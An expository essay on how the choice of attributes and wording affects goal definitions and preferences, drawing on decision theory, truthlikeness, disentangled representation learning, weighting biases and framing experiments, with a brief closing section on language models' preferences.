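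Choosing attributes by naturalness would rule out the digits. It would probably also favor "coat on" over "coat suits the weather", because the second combines a fact about clothing with a fact about the weather. Logic alone can't justify this preference, since one can equally define "coat on" in terms of "in the rain" and "coat suits the weather". The preference requires assuming that coats and rain are more natural to begin with.

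Rice objects that scientists can't use naturalness as a standard. One way to identify natural properties is to find those that would appear in a final theory of physics, but nobody has that theory, so judgements about what is natural depend on the intuitions of metaphysicians. Applying the standard to biology, or to things such as fleas and raincoats, would also seem to require reducing their properties to physical ones.

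Rice recommends starting from what is available. Scientists can use only the measurements, data and mathematical techniques they have, so the variables in a successful model are at most the best of those they could have used. The designer of a planning program is in a similar position. If the program has a rain sensor and a tag on the coat, "coat on" and "in the rain" are the obvious attributes. Using them is a sensible way to build the program, but it would be strange if fitting a different sensor could make a coat desirable.

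Lewis applied naturalness to desires. Someone's behaviour may fit the hypothesis that she wants a long life just as well as the hypothesis that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants one that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis thought that an interpreter should attribute the more natural desire. His principle is a good reason not to attribute a desire for the twos digit to the agent in the raincoat example. It helps less in choosing between "coat on" and "coat suits the weather", because people want suitable clothes, and want them more consistently than they want coats.

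### Miller's weather

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar problem for fifty years. Some false theories seem closer to the truth than others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that this matters because classifying theories only as true or false is too coarse to measure how well an inquiry is going. In 1974 David Miller showed that if we measure closeness by counting the features a theory gets right, the count depends on which features we list.

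Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann's forecast | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bob's forecast | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Ann makes one mistake and Bob makes three if we count by hot, rainy and windy, but Ann makes three and Bob makes one if we count by hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The facts on either list determine the facts on the other, so both lists describe the same weather and the same forecasts.

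"Minnesotan" has the same form as "the coat suits the weather". Miller's argument also shares with the failure of substitution in von Wright's logic the premise that a basic sentence in one language can be a compound in another.

One reply is that closeness to the truth is relative to a set of concepts. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, rejects Miller's demand that the verdict stay the same under translation. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* likewise evaluates theories relative to a system of basic concepts, which may include "rainy" and "windy" or "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". Similarly, in the logic of van Benthem and colleagues, a preference is incomplete without a list of what to hold equal. The reply removes the contradiction, but people who want to know whether science is getting closer to the truth may feel that it doesn't answer their question. The Stanford Encyclopedia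 of Philosophy names translation as one of two serious problems for accounts that measure truthlikeness by similarity.

Miller also gave a numerical version. Suppose one forecast is 2 degrees too high for town A and 2 degrees too low for town B, while a second forecast is 1 degree too high for both. The second forecast is closer for each town. But we can also describe the temperatures by their sum and by A's temperature plus twice B's. The first forecast gets the sum exactly right and is 2 too low on the other quantity, while the second is 2 too high on the sum and 3 too high on the other quantity. The first forecast is now closer on both quantities.

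In *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, Eyre (2023) says that normal scientific practice conflicts with Miller's conclusion that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. His solution accounts for errors in observations and predictions, and he proves it for linear transformations and normally distributed errors. Accounting for errors could help because, if we measure distances relative to the errors' typical size and how they vary together, a linear change of variables changes the forecasts and the errors together and leaves the distances the same.

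The information about errors plays roughly the same role for forecasts as probabilities and values play in Jeffrey's theory of desirability, where the averages are the same under every description. Wellman and Doyle's definition uses only a preference order, which doesn't measure how much changing an attribute matters. Miller's problem therefore has a remedy in the numerical case that isn't available for goals without further assumptions about the agent.

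### Learning separate factors from data

Statistics might also provide a list of attributes. In machine learning, a *disentangled* representation describes data by separate factors, such as the position and colour of an object in an image, so that changing one factor changes only one number in the description. Many researchers hoped that programs could learn such representations without supervision, meaning from data with no labels for the factors.

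Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without added assumptions. Suppose that two or more statistically independent factors, z₁ to z_d, generate the data, with a joint density

p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d).

Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that turn these factors into new ones with exactly the same joint distribution, while almost everywhere

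∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

The condition on the derivatives means that a change in any old factor changes every new one. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Either the old factors or the new ones can therefore explain the same data. A method that has only the data can't tell these explanations apart. If its representation separates the old factors, it mixes up the new ones, so it fails if the new ones generated the data. Locatello and colleagues point out that researchers already knew similar results about recovering independent signals. Their theorem adds a pair of descriptions that are completely entangled, and covers distributions that change when rotated, such as uniform ones.

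The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have a structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. To test this, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each method, seven sets of images and 50 random starting points. The starting point and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. They also did not find that disentangled representations let later programs learn from fewer examples.

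Their longer account, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. The shorter *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) discusses the consequences for practitioners.

The coat example is a small case of this problem. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to wear the coat, "coat on" and "in the rain" are statistically independent, but so are "coat suits the weather" and "in the rain". If she instead wears it 90% of the time in the rain and 10% of the time otherwise, "coat on" depends heavily on rain, while the coat suits the weather 90% of the time in either case. A program that searches for independent factors would then choose the restructured list. That list would match her preferences only because she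 usually dresses according to them. If she wore a uniform that included the coat on fixed days, the same program would choose "coat on", although she would still want the coat only in the rain.

Statistical independence can still help detect ill-defined variables, which can cause mistakes when researchers apply standard methods for finding causes. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) detect such variables by representing data in terms of independent components.

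Much of the research since the theorem has asked what extra information is enough to recover the factors. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues showed that a program can recover them, apart from some simple transformations, if it is also given a variable, such as the time or a class label, that affects the factors in sufficiently varied ways. That same year, Francesco Locatello and colleagues used pairs of observations that differ in only some of their factors. In 2023, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues used data from interventions. These results are consistent with the theorem because each relies on information or assumptions that the theorem leaves out.

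For the agent with the raincoat, the corresponding information might be observations from just before and just after she puts on her coat. The weather and the dog would be the same in both, which would justify programming "coat on" as a separate factor. The program would then return to the original list, where the coat is an attribute but isn't a goal.

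## When a new description changes the preferences themselves

So far, the agent in the raincoat example has ranked her eight outcomes in the same order under every list of attributes. Real people sometimes rank the same outcomes differently when they are described in different words, and then a condition may become desirable even though the matched pairs stay the same.

### Two effects

Write ≿_φ for the order in which someone ranks outcomes when the framing φ describes them. A condition γ is then a goal in φ if, in every matched pair,

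(γ, ω_β) ≿_φ (¬γ, ω_β).

A new framing can change whether a goal is desirable by changing which outcomes are matched for comparison, the preference order, or both. Wellman and Doyle's definition allows only the first, because it uses a single preference order for all framings.

The parent who would like higher pay at equal hours, but not at an equal hourly rate, is consistent, because her two answers concern different pairs of jobs. Suppose she then receives two letters describing the same job. One offers 1,200 a week for 48 hours, and the other offers 1,200 a week at 25 an hour. If she prefers her present job to the first offer but prefers the second offer to her present job, she has ranked the same two jobs in opposite orders, and a difference in the jobs being compared can't explain the reversal.

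A researcher can separate the effects by asking people to rank complete outcomes under each description. If the rankings are the same, any disagreement about a single condition comes from the matching.

An analyst who restructures a client's list of goals, for example by replacing "coat on" with "the coat suits the weather", assumes that the client will rank the outcomes as before and only find her preferences easier to state. If the new list changes her ranking, the analyst can't tell whether the goals on it are hers or a product of the questions.

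### Dividing an attribute

In an additive model, analysts usually scale the weights to add up to 1. If they split one attribute into several that together cover the same things, the weights of the parts should normally add up to the weight of the whole. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* by describing three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail.

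The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. Since a preference order ranks whole outcomes, part of the effect may come from how people report weights rather than from what they prefer.

Later experiments also found that dividing an objective changes its weight. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed fifteen studies of weighting, and all five that focused on splitting reported this effect. In some experiments it occurred even after researchers had told people to avoid it.

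Group averages can mislead, however. In an example from Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), an objective's average weight rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when people weighted its four attributes separately. Yet one participant included in those averages was almost perfectly consistent, with weights of 0.77 and 0.79. Pöyhönen's experiments still found changes in individuals' weights, but in both directions. According to *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight, and may change which attributes rank highest.

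Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers mainly to rank attributes. If a method starts by giving 10 points to the least important of four attributes, someone might score the four 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the method starts by giving 100 to the most important, the same person might score them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top attribute then gets half the total weight under the first method and 29% under the second.

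Some methods calculate attribute weights only from the order in which a person ranks the attributes. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that these methods can easily produce a bias when the list of attributes changes. One standard formula gives two attributes weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and three attributes weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. If someone ranks A above B, and still ranks A first after the analyst divides B into two, B's total weight rises from 0.25 to 0.39 even though the person hasn't changed their mind about anything.

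Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose the agent in the raincoat example moves only halfway from equal weights to her true ones. Suppose also that the analyst uses the restructured list but splits "no fleas" into "the dog isn't scratching" and "there are no fleas in the house", which matter equally to the agent.

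| | True weight | Reported, three attributes | Reported, four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the rain | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Coat suits the weather | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| No fleas (both parts together) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

With three attributes, her reported weights still rank staying out of the rain above getting rid of the fleas. With four, that order is reversed, so the analyst would advise her to go out in the rain for the dog's sake. Every condition on the list would still be a goal, because each has a positive weight. In earlier sections, the goals changed while the order of preference stayed fixed. Here only the order changes, so a designer who checked only the goals would miss it.

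A higher total weight can be correct. If the analyst instead divides "the coat suits the weather", which had a weight of 1, into "dry" and "not overdressed", each part also needs a weight of 1 to reproduce the agent's values. Only one part can be false at a time, so together they never change an outcome's value by more than 1.

Training may help some people avoid the bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case about regulating a lake and river. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents, whose preferences such an analysis would normally need to record, showed it. The total weight the residents gave grew in proportion to the number of parts.

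Marttunen and colleagues also compared 61 environmental and energy applications and concluded that the structure of the list can substantially influence the weights. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments, because analysts may go into more detail about what their clients care about most.

Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, found a large effect on risky choices without asking people for weights. They showed 400 people pairs of gambles in a table, with a column for each possible event and its probability. For example, one gamble might pay 20 with a 40% chance and the other 15 with a 60% chance. Splitting the 60% column into two 30% columns leaves every payoff and its total probability unchanged. When the researchers split the column that favoured the safer gamble, the share choosing that gamble rose by about 19.5 percentage points. A second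 split added 6 or 7 points, and further splits added little. Moving one of the new columns to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9 points. The experiment split events rather than attributes, but it shows that layout can alter choices between whole options.

### Gains, losses and units

The best-known wording experiment is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. An outbreak threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme. In 2014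 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found an effect in the same direction but about half as large.

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) discuss a 1982 study in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between two treatments for lung cancer.

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
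| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Among people shown the number of survivors, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those shown the number of deaths (10, 32 and 66 for surgery; 0, 23 and 78 for radiation). If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 in every 100 people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

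Units can matter too. In Consumer Reports' *Auto Buyers' Valuation of Fuel Economy* (2018), people who saw the full official fuel label would pay roughly $1,200 for one extra mile per gallon, while those who saw only the annual fuel cost would pay about $450. The full label gives more information, so the two descriptions differ in more than wording. The five-year fuel cost is closer to a restatement of the annual cost, and people who saw it would pay a little over $560.

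*Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* suggests one way such differences arise. Miles per gallon, fuel costs and tons of greenhouse gas all express a car's fuel economy, but each draws attention to a different reason for caring about it. A buyer who values the environment may not think of it until she sees the emissions figure. Her choice then changes with the description, but the new choice may reflect her values better.

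### Names for actions

Economists have also changed the names of actions while leaving the money the same. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with six versions of the game that differed only in their labels. People were less generous when the generous action was called "boost" than when it was called "donate".

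Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review similar results in other games:

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People refuse more often when the label is "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is "reducing the proposer's payoff".
- In a game with a choice between equal shares and a larger but unequal total, people favour equality when the labels are "more fair" and "less fair". They favour the larger total when the labels are "more generous" and "less generous".
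- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. More people cooperate when researchers call it the "community game" than when they call it the "Wall Street game".

Some changes in presentation have no reliable effect. Some researchers gave the money to the recipient at the start and let the dictator take it. Two of the studies in the review found more generosity in this version, but four others didn't reproduce the result.

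Adding an option can also change choices among the existing ones. In an experiment by John List, the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Giving $2.50 or nothing had the same payoffs as before, but giving nothing may look decent rather than mean when the dictator could have taken money.

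### Making description part of the preference

Capraro, Halpern and Perc call preferences *outcome-based* if they depend only on who the players are and how much money each receives. These preferences can include a concern for equality or for other people's income, but such preferences can't explain why labels matter. They therefore argue for *language-based* preferences, in which utility also depends on how people describe the actions.

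The 2024 paper by Capraro and colleagues turns this idea into a prediction about the dictator game. It assumes that people consider giving nothing, half or everything, and that they care about both the money and how positive each action sounds. Let S₀, S½ and S₁ be scores for how positive the three descriptions sound. The predicted pull towards generosity is

- S½ − S₀, if giving everything sounds no better than giving half;
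- (S½ + S₁)/2 − S₀, if giving everything sounds better.

The first case leaves out giving everything because it costs more than giving half and sounds no better. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4 the instructions from 61 experimental conditions in 12 articles and asked how people in the relevant country would rate each action from 1 to 7, which produced the scores. They report that the scores help explain generosity beyond what the payoffs do. This supports a link between wording and behaviour, but we can't tell from a single score whether people respond to how pleasant a word is or to a moral rule it brings to mind.

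Blume and colleagues offer a more general theory. Standard decision theory starts with a set of possible states of the world and a set of outcomes, and treats an action as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Blume and colleagues start instead with descriptions. In their theory, people choose among short programs such as "if the share price is below $600 at noon, buy 100 shares, else buy none". The condition after "if" is a *test*, a statement that may be true or false.

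The person has preferences among these programs, and the theory constructs the rest. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are a set of states, a set of outcomes, probabilities P and utilities u that represent them. When the person can compare any two programs, she prefers a to b exactly when

the sum of P(s) × u(a(s)) over all states s is greater than the sum of P(s) × u(b(s)),

where a(s) is the outcome of program a in state s. The states and outcomes are therefore part of her view of the problem, and more than one set can represent the same preferences.

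The main axiom is *cancellation*. Take two lists that contain the same choices in different orders, such as (A, B, C) and (B, C, A). If each item on the first list except the last is at least as good as the item in the same place on the second, then the last item on the second list must be at least as good as the last on the first. For these lists, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. In this basic form, cancellation is equivalent to transitivity plus the requirement that every choice be at least as good as itself. A stronger form applies the same idea within each state.

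None of this requires a person to recognize that two descriptions are equivalent. The equivalences she does recognize belong to her *theory*, a set of tests she takes to be true. If her theory includes "90 out of 100 live exactly when 10 out of 100 die", and the same for the other figures, she has to make the same choice under both wordings of the cancer problem. If it doesn't, she can choose surgery under one and radiation under the other and still maximize expected utility, because for her the two wordings describe different situations.

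The same applies to the coat. Someone whose theory implies that the coat suits the weather exactly when it is on in the rain or off indoors can't change her ranking when an analyst switches between the two descriptions, but someone who hasn't made that connection can. Wellman and Doyle use a fixed order, so they assume that all such connections have already been made.

If the states can be whatever fits a person's choices, almost any behaviour may count as maximizing expected utility. Blume and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Konrad Grabiszewski for finite problems. They conclude that the empirical content of expected utility theory comes from what the states and outcomes mean. They take no position on whether failing to recognize an equivalence is irrational.

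### Should wording matter?

The usual view is that a rational person's preferences shouldn't depend on wording. A patient who switches treatments when the doctor mentions deaths instead of survivors is responding to something that can't affect how long she lives. A clinic could also exploit her by charging a small fee to switch to surgery, restating the figures as deaths, and charging her again to switch back.

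One reply is that a choice of words can carry information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie found that people are more likely to call a half-filled glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably infer from the phrase that it probably was. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people read it this way, and that the framing effect disappeared when he specified exact numbers. Other researchers have found an effect even with unambiguous wording, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

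Information could also explain the effect of the name "community game", since the name may lead players to expect cooperation from each other. It is a weaker explanation for the effects of wording in the dictator game, where the recipient does nothing. Capraro, Halpern and Perc review experiments on the dictator and ultimatum games that link these effects to what people think is morally right.

If someone cares whether she is refusing an unfair offer or harming another player, a list of payments leaves out something that matters to her. Wellman and Doyle require an outcome to include everything the agent cares about, so it must include the moral character of the act. The two labels then describe different outcomes, and her preference order need not have changed.

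That reply is too broad if it applies to every case, because one could add "described in terms of deaths" to the outcome of a treatment and conclude that no wording ever changes anyone's preferences. A reasonable check is to show the person both descriptions and explain that they are equivalent. A patient who then wants to make the same choice under both was probably making a mistake at first, but a player who still thinks that taking money is worse than not giving it is expressing a preference. Pöyhönen recommends a similar check for weights, in which the analyst divides an attribute, shows the client any inconsistency and asks her to explain it.

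### Language models

Researchers have begun to ask the same question about language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues inferred models' preferences from their choices between many pairs of described outcomes, and reported that these preferences stayed similar when they reworded or translated the questions. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that wording strongly affected models' answers to moral dilemmas. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when a question was about refraining from an action instead of taking it. The human participants didn't show this bias. The two findings are compatible, because a preference order inferred from many comparisons can be stable even when some individual answers depend on the wording.
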